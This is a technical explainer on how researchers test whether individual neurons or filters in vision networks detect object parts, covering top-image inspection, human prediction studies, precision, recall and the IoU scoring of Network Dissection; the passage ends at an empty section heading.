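# Measuring whether a neuron or filter detects an object part

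## What it means for a unit to detect an object part

In computer vision research, a part detector is a unit, or component, of a neural network whose output is high when an image shows a particular part of an object, such as a wheel or a dog's ear, and low when it does not. Engineers train the network on a broader task, usually naming the object or scene in a photograph, without designing any unit to detect parts. Researchers then examine the network's thousands of units and find that some respond to things with familiar names. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, examined a network trained only to name scenes and found a unit that responds to airplanes, although none of the training labels was "airplane". To check a finding like this, researchers score the unit's responses against labels for what the images contain. These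 scores differ considerably in what they measure, so the meaning of "detects" depends on which score is used.

### Filters, activation maps and receptive fields

Most of this research concerns convolutional networks, which process an image in layers. Each layer takes in a stack of number grids (for the first layer, the red, green and blue values of the pixels) and puts out a new stack. One filter produces one grid of the new stack. The filter is a small set of learned weights. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero:

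a(p) = max(0, b + Σ wᵢ hᵢ(p))

Here hᵢ(p) are the input values in the patch around position p, wᵢ are the weights and b is a learned constant. a(p) is the activation at p, and the grid of activations at all positions is the filter's activation map. Since the weights are the same at every position, a filter that gives a high value for a wheel on the left of the picture will give a similar value for a wheel on the right.

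The running example is an imaginary wheel filter in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the 2012 network that most of the early studies examined. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) reports that this layer has 256 filters, each with a 13 × 13 activation map. For a photograph of a car from the side, most of the 169 numbers in the wheel filter's map are at or near zero, with two peaks low in the map where the wheels are.

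Each of those numbers depends on only part of the photograph, called its receptive field, and the architecture fixes the field's size. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) reports a field of 195 × 195 pixels in a 227 × 227 input for this layer, after a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood. A position near the centre therefore covers most of the picture, and a peak there could come from the wheel, the wheel arch or the road underneath.

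In practice, the pixels that affect a unit's activation cover a smaller area than its full receptive field. Zhou and colleagues took the images that activated each unit most, made about 5,000 copies of each with a different 11 × 11 patch covered, and recorded how much the activation changed. The region that affected the activation averaged about 70 pixels across. Even so, a receptive field is only a rough guide to what activated the filter. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) point out in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* that the field is always square, is often much larger than the part, and may not be centred on it.

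A filter counts as one unit, no matter how many positions its map has. Girshick and colleagues describe the pooled layer as having 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 values but only 256 functionally distinct units.

### Where the question came from

In 2009, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues visualised what individual hidden units respond to by generating images that maximise a chosen unit's activity. The claims about object parts that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues later tested quantitatively date from 2013 and concern convolutional networks trained to classify photographs. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) found the nine strongest activations in a set of validation images for each filter in a random subset. They projected each activation back to pixels by running the layers in reverse, and printed the results beside the original image patches. The nine patches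 for one layer-4 filter showed dog faces, those for another showed birds' legs, and those for a layer-5 filter showed keyboards.

Girshick and colleagues used a simpler method, treating a unit "as if it were an object detector in its own right". They computed the unit's activation on about 10 million candidate regions from held-out images, sorted the regions by activation and displayed the top ones. Their main figure shows 16 regions for each of six units, which they chose as a representative sample. One of the six responds to both dog faces and arrays of dots.

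Later authors often cite a third paper alongside these, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. It fits poorly with the other two because it offers no direct evidence about hidden filters. Simonyan and colleagues generated images that maximise the score of an output class and mapped the pixels that influence that score.

An objection soon followed in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (Agrawal, Girshick and Malik, 2014), which shares two authors with the Girshick paper. Agrawal et al. argued that even if the ten images that activate a filter most are all cats, we still don't know how the filter responds to every other cat in the dataset. A real cat filter would fire strongly on all cats and on nothing else, so it would have both high precision and high recall. They tested for this with average precision, which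 combines precision and recall across all thresholds. Only a few classes, including bicycles, people, cars and cats, had a filter that came close.

### Three meanings of "detects"

Someone who calls the imaginary filter a wheel detector could mean any of these:

1. The filter's strongest responses are on wheels.
2. The filter fires on most wheels and on little else.
3. The network uses the filter to recognise wheels, or things that have wheels.

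The first can be true while the second is badly false. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, describe an AlexNet unit in a layer after the convolutional ones. Of the 60 images that most activate it, 59 show monarch butterflies. But the data held 1,241 monarch images, so those 59 are about 5% of them, and the unit's activation was exactly zero on 72 of the monarch images.

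A unit can track wheels closely without meeting the third meaning, because the later layers may give its output hardly any weight. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph of a car and recorded, at each position, the activity of the filter with the strongest response in layer 5 and the probability that the network gave to the correct class. The strongest filter responded to text on the car, while the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. This is only one photograph, but it shows that a strong response need not be an influential one. Even a close match between activations and labels cannot establish the third meaning, which takes an intervention such as ablation, where the unit's output is set to zero to see what the network can no longer do.

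### The usual procedure

Studies of the first two meanings mostly follow the same steps:

1. Run a probe dataset, meaning a set of labelled images, through the network and record the unit's activations.
2. Choose a threshold above which the unit counts as firing, or rank the images by activation.
3. Compare the firings, or the top of the ranking, with the labels.
4. Compute a score for each concept under consideration.
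5. Give the unit the name of the concept with the best score.

Bau and colleagues went through all five with VGG-16, a deeper network than AlexNet. They set each unit's threshold at the value it exceeds at only 1% of positions across all images. They then scored the overlap between the area above the threshold and the area of each of 1,825 concepts, and named each unit after its best match. The airplane unit's overlap score was 9.0%, which sounds low, but the unit did much better on the easier task of detecting whether an image contained an airplane. Using only its peak activation in each image, they separated airplanes from other objects in a different dataset with 85.6% balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on images with and without airplanes).

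Step 5 gives every unit a best match among the 1,825 concepts, even if the unit responds to nothing anyone has a word for, so the choice of minimum score matters a lot. Bau and colleagues left units below 4% out of their summary. The labels in this study came from a segmentation model, a second network that marks which pixels belong to which concept, and any mistakes it makes affect the score. Using the same images to choose a unit's name and to test it also risks overfitting, and Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, advise keeping the two sets apart.

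Other groups fill in the steps differently. Zhou and colleagues showed crowd workers a unit's 60 top-ranked images and asked them to name the common theme and mark the images that did not fit. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues set no minimum threshold. They counted every local peak in the activation map as a detection, used the peak's height as its confidence, and compared the detections with boxes drawn around object parts. A "case" may therefore be an image, a box or a single pixel, and a filter's scores on different kinds of case are not comparable.

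### Hits, misses and the basic scores

The simplest case to count is the image. Suppose a probe dataset has 1,000 images, of which 100 contain a wheel, giving a base rate of 10%. The wheel filter's score for an image is the highest value in its activation map, and it fires if that value is above the threshold. These invented numbers show one possible result:

| | Wheel present | No wheel | Total |
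|---|---|---|---|
| Filter fires | 60 hits | 20 false alarms | 80 |
| Filter does not fire | 40 misses | 880 correct rejections | 920 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

All the basic scores come from these four counts.

- Precision is the share of firings that fall on the concept: hits / (hits + false alarms) = 60/80 = 0.75.
- Recall is the share of wheel images on which the filter fires: hits / (hits + misses) = 60/100 = 0.60.
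- The false alarm rate is the share of wheel-free images on which it fires: false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections) = 20/900, or about 0.02.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms) = 120/180, or about 0.67.
- Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images where the filter fires and a wheel is present, divided by the number where at least one of these holds: hits / (hits + misses + false alarms) = 60/120 = 0.50.

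F1 and IoU carry the same information. Oikarinen and colleagues give the conversion, F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two always rank candidate concepts in the same order, though F1 is higher except at 0 and 1. Neither uses correct rejections, but the false alarm rate does, which is why it can be as low as 2% here while a quarter of the filter's firings are wrong. The fraction of firings that are wrong is called the false discovery rate, and it equals one minus precision.

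All of these numbers depend on the threshold. At a threshold high enough that the filter fires on only 20 images, all with wheels, precision is 1.00 and recall is 0.20. If the threshold is lowered until the filter fires on 200 images, 90 of them with wheels, recall rises to 0.90 and precision falls to 0.45. Someone who saw only the top 20 images would mistakenly think the filter detects wheels without error.

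Gale and colleagues regard how accurate a unit must be to be called a "detector" as partly a question of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some threshold, the unit has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. The wheel filter meets this standard at the threshold in the table, where it has 60 hits, 40 misses and 20 false alarms. It does not meet it at the stricter threshold, where it has 20 hits and 80 misses, or at the looser one, where it has 90 hits and 110 false alarms. A much harsher standard would reserve the word for units that make no errors, and the wheel filter falls far short of that.

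### Authors who reverse the names

Precision and recall depend on what is treated as the prediction and what as the truth. In the calculation above, the filter's activity is the prediction and the concept label is the truth. Oikarinen and colleagues reverse these roles because they are assessing explanations of units, and an explanation such as "this unit responds to wheels" is a prediction of when the unit will fire. An image where the filter fires without a wheel is a false alarm in the table, but in their scheme it is a miss, because the explanation did not predict the firing.

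This convention swaps the names precision and recall. If the unit is the detector, precision is the chance that a wheel is present when the filter fires, 0.75 in the example. Oikarinen and colleagues call this recall, and they use precision for the chance that the filter fires when a wheel is present, 0.60. F1 and IoU stay the same because they weight misses and false alarms equally. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that their choice is arbitrary and that Zhou and colleagues, among others, use the opposite one.

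A small example in the paper shows how easily the difference in convention could mislead. A unit fires on pictures of two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. As a detector of the label "animal", the unit has precision 1, because every firing is on an animal, and recall 0.5, because it fires on half of the animals. The paper's table gives recall 1 and precision 0.5. The paper's warning that recall cannot tell the right label, "pet", from one that is too broad therefore applies to what most vision papers call precision. From here on, this report always treats the unit as the detector and converts results from papers that use the other convention.

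Gale and colleagues define the false alarm rate in the usual way, as the share of images outside the class that exceed the threshold, but they report rates above 99% for units that separate butterflies from other images rather well, which is inconsistent with that definition. Their best unit scores 0.91 on informedness, which is recall minus the false alarm rate. Recall cannot exceed 1, so the unit's false alarm rate is at most 0.09. The 99% is actually the false discovery rate, the share of the unit's firings that are not monarch butterflies. The term "average precision" also varies between papers. Zhou and colleagues use it for the mean of the precision scores of a layer's units, while Agrawal and colleagues use it for the area under the precision-recall curve.

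## Judging a unit by the images that activate it most

Zeiler and Fergus, and Girshick and colleagues, looked at the strongest activations themselves and described what they saw. Later groups turned this into a measurement by showing the images to other people and counting their answers. For a filter, the procedure is:

1. Rank a large set of images by the filter's peak activation and keep the top ones, usually somewhere between 5 and 60.
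2. Mark the region of each image that produced the activation.
3. Ask people what the marked regions have in common.
4. Divide the number of images that fit the answer by the number shown.

If 51 of the imaginary wheel filter's top 60 images have a wheel in the marked region, the filter scores 51/60 = 0.85. This is its precision when the threshold is set just below the 60th-strongest activation. Nobody has to label the images beforehand, because the people who look at them name the concept.

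### Sixty images and a crowd

Zhou and colleagues applied the procedure to two networks with AlexNet's architecture. One was trained to name objects using 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted by object category. The other was trained to name scenes, such as bedrooms and streets, using 2.4 million photographs. They ranked about 200,000 other images, half of objects and half of scenes, and found the active regions with the occlusion method described earlier.

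Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, saw the active regions of a unit's top 60 images. They described a common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six groups: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes. Each set also included three catch images on which the unit had a strongly negative score, and workers could not submit the form until they had marked all three as misfits. This check stops people who click without looking, but it does little to prevent careless labels, because images with such low scores are easy to spot.

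The pass mark was 75%, or 45 images out of 60, and around 60% of the units in each layer passed. In the early layers, more of the passing units had themes like "blue" or "horizontal lines", and in the later layers more had objects or scenes as themes. Object parts were more common in the network trained on objects than in the one trained on scenes, and most common around the object network's fourth convolutional layer.

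A pass mark of 75% is fairly lenient, because a unit with 45 lamps and 15 unrelated things in its top 60 images counts as a lamp unit. The score also depends on how the worker words the theme, since the worker picks it after seeing the images and a broader theme fits more of them. Suppose the nine misfits in the wheel filter's top 60 are clocks and dinner plates. A worker who types "wheel" gives the filter 0.85, and one who types "round things" gives it 1.00.

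### Ten images for each object class

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues designed a version of this test for object parts. They took the 256 filters in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet fine-tuned for object detection and asked about each filter separately for 16 object classes, such as car, cat and bottle, which made 4,096 questions. For each question, an annotator saw the ten images of the class that activated the filter most, darkened except where the filter was active, with a green square marking the peak. The annotator decided whether the highlighted areas covered the same concept in at least seven of the ten images. If they did, the annotator named the concept and classed it as a semantic part, background or something else. Otherwise, the annotator could answer "no" or "not sure".

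Two expert annotators each labeled half of the classes, plus one class from the other's half as a check. On the shared classes, they chose the same one of the five answers 79% of the time. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because most answers in the study were "no". Two people answering at random, but giving each answer at the study's average rate, would agree on about 62% of the questions.

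Averaged over the 16 classes, 7% of the filters (18 of 256) matched a semantic part, 3% matched background such as grass, road or sky, and 10% matched something else. Most of this last group matched colours or textures, but some matched pieces of parts, several parts together, or regions that straddled a part and the background. The annotators were unsure about a few filters and could not identify a concept for the remaining 78%.

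This result looks much worse than the 60% in the crowd study, but part of the gap may come from how the question was asked. A wheel filter is judged on its ten strongest cat images as well as its ten strongest car images, and the answer for cats will usually be "no" because cats have no wheels. The 7% is the share of filters that match some part of one given class, so the share that match a part of at least one of the 16 classes could be much higher.

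Examining each object class separately also revealed filters that a single ranking might have made look more selective than they are. One filter responded to wheels in images of cars, legs in images of cows and paws in images of cats. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues take this to mean that it responds to several kinds of stimulus, possibly because of some higher-order pattern that people do not notice. If the top ten images across all classes happened to show cars, the same filter would look like a wheel detector.

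### Images made to order

Researchers can also generate images that activate a unit, as Erhan and colleagues did in 2009. In this technique, called activation maximisation, a program adjusts an image step by step to increase the activation. Adjusting the pixels directly tends to produce unrecognisable noise, so Gale and colleagues used an image generator, a second network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a realistic picture. They searched for lists whose pictures strongly activated the unit, made 100 pictures for each unit and arranged them in a ten-by-ten panel.

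Five or six volunteers judged whether the pictures in each panel had an object, an animal or a place in common, and named it if so. They were instructed to answer "no" if the pictures shared only a colour, a shape or a texture. The table gives the share of units for which at least 80% of the judges said "yes". For those units it also shows how often the judges' name matched the class of the photograph that activated the unit most.

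| Layer of AlexNet | Units shown | Consistently recognisable | Name agrees with top photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 (last convolutional layer) | 256 | 4.3% | 34.1% |
| fc6 (first fully connected layer) | 2,048 | 3.1% | 23.3% |
| Output layer | 995 | 59.3% | 95.4% |

The output layer provides a check on the method. Training assigns each output unit a known class, but for about four in ten of these units the volunteers could not consistently see an object in the pictures. Some hidden units that failed may therefore respond to something nameable that the pictures did not convey. The rule against colours and textures also excludes many of the themes that counted as a success in the crowd study. So the 4.3% is good evidence that few units in this layer have preferred images that look like one familiar object, but much weaker evidence about parts or textures.

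The images that activate a unit most can mislead even when they show something recognisable. Volunteers named "dogs" for conv5 unit 183, and the photograph that activated it most was of a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor".

### Why the top of the ranking is not enough

All of these studies measure precision at the extreme top of the ranking, and the arithmetic shows how little of the data that covers. Suppose that 20,000 of 200,000 images contain a wheel. The top 60 can include at most 60 of them, so at that threshold even a perfect wheel filter has a recall of 0.003. A poor filter can match it exactly. Here are three invented filters, each of which has wheels in all of its top 60 images:

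| | Score on top 60 | Firings at a lower threshold | Firings on wheels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 1.00 | 18,500 | 18,000 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Filter B | 1.00 | 400 | 380 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Filter C | 1.00 | 60,000 | 18,000 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

Filter A is close to what most people mean by a wheel detector. Filter B might respond only to the spoked wheels of racing bicycles. Filter C's moderate activations fall mostly on things other than wheels.

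Units similar to filter B exist in real networks. Zhou and colleagues found six units in one layer, all labelled by workers as lamp units, that each responded to a different type of lamp. Each unit would presumably miss most lamps of the other types, and a top-60 score cannot show this. The monarch butterfly unit described earlier is a more extreme case.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found that 59 of the 105 parts annotated in their dataset had a matching filter according to human judges, compared with 34 when measured by average precision. They attribute the difference to the ten-image test being easier to pass, since it ignores weaker activations, false alarms elsewhere in the data and most instances of the part.

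### Can people predict what a unit will do?

Someone who understands a unit from its top images should be able to predict its response to a new image. Borowski and colleagues built a test on this idea in 2021, and Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran it on 767 units from nine networks. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then picked which of two new images, one from each end of the unit's activation ranking, activated it more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. About 30 people judged each unit.

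People predicted correctly about 80% of the time for every network when the examples were photographs. Synthetic images helped less for every network. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, a 2014 design with 6.8 million parameters, to much larger ones trained on up to 400 million images. None of the newer networks was easier to predict than GoogLeNet.

The 80% success rate came from the easiest comparison available, because the two new images were from the extreme ends of the ranking. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with new images from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of the unit's activations, keeping the examples the same. Success dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, where an image still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of images do. With synthetic examples, it fell almost to chance. Units that people had predicted well in the easy version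 were not reliably predictable in the harder ones.

Zimmermann and colleagues found that the distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. This is some evidence against the objection that the unit responds to something else in the harder images, in which case the activations might form separate clumps, with the top images in their own. The drop is probably the best experimental evidence that top images give people a poor idea of a unit's moderate responses.

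Tests with people are expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a formula. It uses a model of visual similarity that other researchers had tuned to human judgements. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity of a new image q to a set of examples E, with E⁺ the strongly activating examples and E⁻ the weakly activating ones. Then

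d(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

p = σ(α · [d(q⁺) − d(q⁻)])

Here q⁺ and q⁻ are the strongly and weakly activating new images, σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and α is a constant that sets how close p gets to 0 or 1. p estimates the probability of a correct choice, and a unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs. The scores correlated with human success at 0.80 across units, close to the maximum of 0.82 possible given the noise in the human data. The formula also predicted which units would be easy or hard, and tests with 236 new participants confirmed the predictions.

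Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. GoogLeNet scored highest, and networks that classify ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower (a correlation of about −0.5). An untrained network already scored above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to colour. After a single pass through the training data, its average score rose to about 0.93, then declined as the network got better at its task. A high score means that a unit's top images resemble one another and differ from its bottom images, which can be true of a unit that has learned nothing about objects.

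How understandable a unit looks can also depend on how its images are made. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a similar two-choice test in which 174 people saw only synthetic images for units in three networks. Both the network and the method of making the images affected how often participants chose correctly.

### Tests on newer networks

A control experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) cast doubt on the two-choice test. It replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should have dropped to 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (a network that cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another). They could still see the weakly activating examples, so they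 could work out the answer by elimination. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Subtracting the new baselines reverses the order, putting ViT-B/32 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 23 points above its own. The automated score is open to the same objection because its formula also uses the weakly activating examples.

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice test with two tasks that participants could not solve by elimination. They also tested "features" instead of single units. To find these features, they trained a sparse autoencoder for each of six vision transformers. This is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any one image patch. Each entry in the list is a feature, which draws on many units. Participants saw the nine images that activated a feature most, with heatmaps of where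 it was active, plus one synthetic image. In one task, they clicked where they thought the feature would appear in a new image. In the other, they described the feature in words and rated their confidence.

On a scale where 50 is chance, people's clicks scored 86 for a transformer trained on labelled ImageNet classes. They scored about 80 for CLIP and DINOv3 and about 71 for SigLIP and DINOv2, four general-purpose models of the same size class trained without those labels. People could therefore often find a feature in a new image, but they did less well with the models now in wide use. Their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, since it was highest for DINOv2, which had the lowest click score. A researcher's confidence about the theme of a grid of top images may well be just as unreliable.

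Across the six models, features were easier to find and describe when their activity was concentrated in a small area (a correlation of 0.91 with the click score). This would favour features for compact parts over those for whole scenes. But six models are a small sample, and in 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relation of this kind among single units. Participants in the clicking task also only have to say where a feature appears in an image, not whether it appears at all, so false alarms don't count against the feature.

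A small user study in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) comes closer to testing that. Its 21 initial participants named a feature from five top images, then predicted low, medium or high activation for 16 patches in each of ten more images. Five of these were top images and five were random, so a participant who named too broad a theme would predict activation where there was none. But the study covered only two features, both among the most strongly activating, and the analysis excluded people whose explanations for both were missing or very vague. The study is therefore more useful as a design than as evidence about features in general. Even with only two features, the task took participants 25 minutes on average.

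### What people find without a list

The main argument for using top images is that they need no fixed vocabulary, whereas a score computed against existing labels can only match a unit to one of those labels. Zhou and colleagues let workers type their own descriptions for this reason. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues turned to human judges because their dataset, the most complete one for parts at the time, had no labels for some parts, such as car door handles.

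The judges found parts that the dataset had missed. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues count 29 of them, although their printed list has 28 entries. They include five parts of the bicycle (frame, hub, spokes, tire and tube), four of the bottle, the grill of a car and the nose of an aeroplane. For several animals, the dataset labeled the torso as a single part, but the judges saw filters that responded to the belly or the back. A filter that detects bellies well would score poorly if it were compared only with the "torso" label. The judges could also report that a filter responded to a wing together with a tail, or to half a wheel, and few datasets have labels for those.

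Top images are therefore useful for forming hypotheses about a unit, especially where labels are missing or too coarse, but they are a poor way to confirm them. A researcher who finds a belly filter this way still has to label bellies across the whole dataset to learn how many the filter misses. Collecting human judgments is also slow and expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

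## Scoring the overlap between activation maps and labelled pixels

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) avoided the cost of human judges by using images whose pixels already had labels. Once the images are labelled, scoring another thousand filters takes only computer time. The overlap score for the 2020 airplane unit comes from a later version of this method.

### The labelled images

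The labels come from Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections. They merged synonyms, dropped positional distinctions such as "left" and "top", and kept only labels with at least ten images.

| Type of label | Labels | Average images per label | Area that a label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | Whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | Outlined region |
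| Part | 234 | 854 | Outlined region |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | Outlined region |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | Whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | Individual pixels, labelled by a program |

These counts add up to 1,376, but *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same work, gives the total as 1,197, possibly because some words appear under more than one type. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

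Both papers acknowledge the problem of a fixed vocabulary. Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018) faced it in *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, which studied networks trained to find breast cancer. Their mammograms had outlines for lesions but not for the many other things a radiologist can name. They used Network Dissection's method to highlight each filter's active regions, but instead of computing the overlap score, they asked two radiologists and a medical physicist to describe what they saw. The descriptions included "calcified vessels" and "masses with spiculated edge".

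### From activation map to score

For one filter k, the procedure is:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and collect all the values in the filter's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold T that only 0.5% of these values exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the label mask by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between map positions with weighted averages of the nearest values.
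4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches T. Call this active region M(x) for image x.
5. For each concept c, with labelled region L(x), compute

   IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

   where the bars count pixels and both sums run over the images that have at least one label of the same type as c.
6. Name the filter after the concept with the highest IoU, and count it as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

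Each filter has its own threshold, so a filter with large outputs gets no advantage over one with small outputs. In a 13 × 13 map, 0.5% of the 169 positions is less than one per image on average, but the imaginary wheel filter might be active at several positions in a photograph of a car and at none in most other photographs.

The formula adds up pixels over the whole dataset before dividing, so large instances of a concept count for more than small ones. A wheel that fills 100 × 100 pixels has the same weight as a hundred wheels of 10 × 10 pixels. A filter can therefore miss most wheels and still score well if it covers the biggest ones.

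Scoring only images with the same type of label prevents a different error. Broden's texture photographs have no part labels, so if they were included, the wheel filter's response to an actual wheel in one of them would count as a false alarm. But the restriction also excludes some real false alarms, so the filter's score for "wheel" does not fall if it fires on spiral patterns in the texture photographs.

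In this invented example, a set of images with both part and object labels contains 100 million pixels. The wheel filter is active on 1 million of them. Wheels cover 0.8 million pixels, of which 0.3 million are active. Cars cover 6 million, of which 0.9 million are active.

- For "wheel", IoU = 0.3 / (1 + 0.8 − 0.3) = 0.20.
- For "car", IoU = 0.9 / (1 + 6 − 0.9) = 0.15.

The filter is labelled "wheel", although only 30% of its active pixels are on wheels and 90% are on cars. "Car" scores lower because cars cover six times as much area as the filter's active pixels, so most car pixels fall outside the active region wherever the filter fires. The best-label rule thus favours concepts about as large as the active region.

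Bau and colleagues summarise a layer by its number of "unique detectors", which is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector. Ten wheel filters therefore add only one to this count.

### Do people agree with the names?

Bau and colleagues tested the names on an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, comparing them with human descriptions from the earlier crowd study by Zhou, Khosla and colleagues. In the longer paper, Zhou and colleagues explain that three people described each unit, and the researchers kept the most common description, or the most confident one if all three differed. New raters then judged whether that description was valid. Units that passed counted as interpretable, including 194 of the 256 in the last convolutional layer.

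For these units, raters saw a phrase and 15 top images with the active regions highlighted. They voted on whether the phrase described most of the regions, without knowing whether a person or the program had written it.

| Layer | Interpretable units | Human phrase judged descriptive | Automatic label judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
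| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

For the part units in conv5, the figures were 88% for the human phrases and 75% for the automatic labels, but there were only 16 such units. The automatic labels did worst on textures, at 39% against 96% for the human phrases. Some disagreements are near misses, such as a conv4 unit for which the program chose "crosswalk" and people had written "horizontal lines".

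How the units were selected affects both conv5 figures. The comparison includes only units whose human descriptions had already passed a test, which favours the human phrases. It leaves out the 62 units whose descriptions failed. If the automatic labels were wrong for all 62, the share of good labels in the whole layer would be about 54% instead of 71%.

As in the earlier studies, the raters saw only top images. The published table breaks the votes down by layer and label type but not by IoU, so it does not show whether 0.04 is a sensible threshold.

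### The highest possible score and the score by chance

The size of a concept limits the IoU that any filter can get for it. Let q be the share of pixels where the filter is active and p the share that the concept covers. The overlap cannot be larger than the smaller of the two regions, and the union cannot be smaller than the larger one. Therefore

maximum IoU = min(p, q) / max(p, q)

With q = 0.005, a concept cannot reach a score of 0.04 if it covers less than 0.02% of the pixels (0.0002 / 0.005 = 0.04) or more than 12.5% (0.005 / 0.125 = 0.04), even when the overlap is as large as possible.

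The same IoU can also correspond to very different levels of precision. If P is the share of active pixels on the concept (pixel precision) and R is the share of the concept's pixels that are active (pixel recall), then

IoU = 1 / (1/P + 1/R − 1)

When the active and labelled regions are the same size, precision (P) equals recall (R), and an IoU of 0.04 means that about 7.7% of the active pixels are on the concept. If their sizes differ, this percentage can be anywhere from 4% to 100%.

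Chance provides a useful comparison. If the active region fell on the images at random, it would cover the concept on a share qp of all pixels, so

IoU by chance = qp / (q + p − qp)

The table applies these formulas with q = 0.005.

| Share of pixels covered by the concept | Maximum IoU | Pixel precision at IoU 0.04 | Pixel recall at IoU 0.04 | IoU by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.04 | 4% | 100% | 0.0002 |
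| 0.1% | 0.20 | 4.6% | 23% | 0.0008 |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 7.7% | 7.7% | 0.0025 |
| 2% | 0.25 | 19% | 4.8% | 0.0040 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% | 4.2% | 0.0046 |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% | 4% | 0.0048 |

The chance level never exceeds q, so an IoU of 0.04 is at least eight times what random placement would give. The cut-off is therefore low as a standard of accuracy but well above chance for any one concept. (Choosing the best of more than a thousand concepts makes lucky matches more likely, which is a separate problem.)

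The cut-off is also much stricter for some types of label than for others. Each pixel in Broden has one of 11 colour names, so an average colour covers about 9% of the pixels. The maximum IoU for such a colour is 0.055, and a filter needs a pixel precision of about 74% to pass. A filter for a part that covers 0.5% of the pixels needs a precision of only 7.7%. Comparing the numbers of colour and part detectors in a layer is therefore risky.

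These figures apply when the filter is active on 0.5% of the pixels in the images used for the score. That is true for colours, because every image has colour labels. For parts, the threshold is set using all images, but the score uses only images with part labels. If a quarter of the pixels are in part-labelled images and the wheel filter fires only there, q rises to 2% in that subset. Concepts that can reach 0.04 then cover between 0.08% and 50% of the pixels, and the chance level can be as high as 0.02. The 1% threshold of the 2020 study also changes the limits, so its IoU scores are not directly comparable with those from 2017.

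### Coarse maps and small parts

A position in AlexNet's 13 × 13 map covers a square of the input image about 17 pixels wide, or roughly 300 pixels in area. Suppose a distant wheel measures 10 × 10 pixels and the filter marks one such square around it. The filter has found the wheel, but the IoU for that image is only about 100/300 = 0.33. In the 7 × 7 map of a standard ResNet's last convolutional layer, one position covers about 1,000 pixels, so the same detection would have an IoU of about 0.10.

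Interpolation also distorts the size of the marked region. If a single position is active and its neighbours are at zero, the region's size depends on how far the peak rises above the threshold. A peak at twice the threshold gives a region of about 0.6 squares, while a peak at ten times the threshold gives about 2.7, even if the wheel is the same size in both cases.

Bau and colleagues describe IoU as comparable across networks. This is doubtful for small parts, because the score depends on the map's resolution as well as on what the filter responds to. Testing only whether the peak falls on the part would avoid much of this problem.

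### What happens below the threshold

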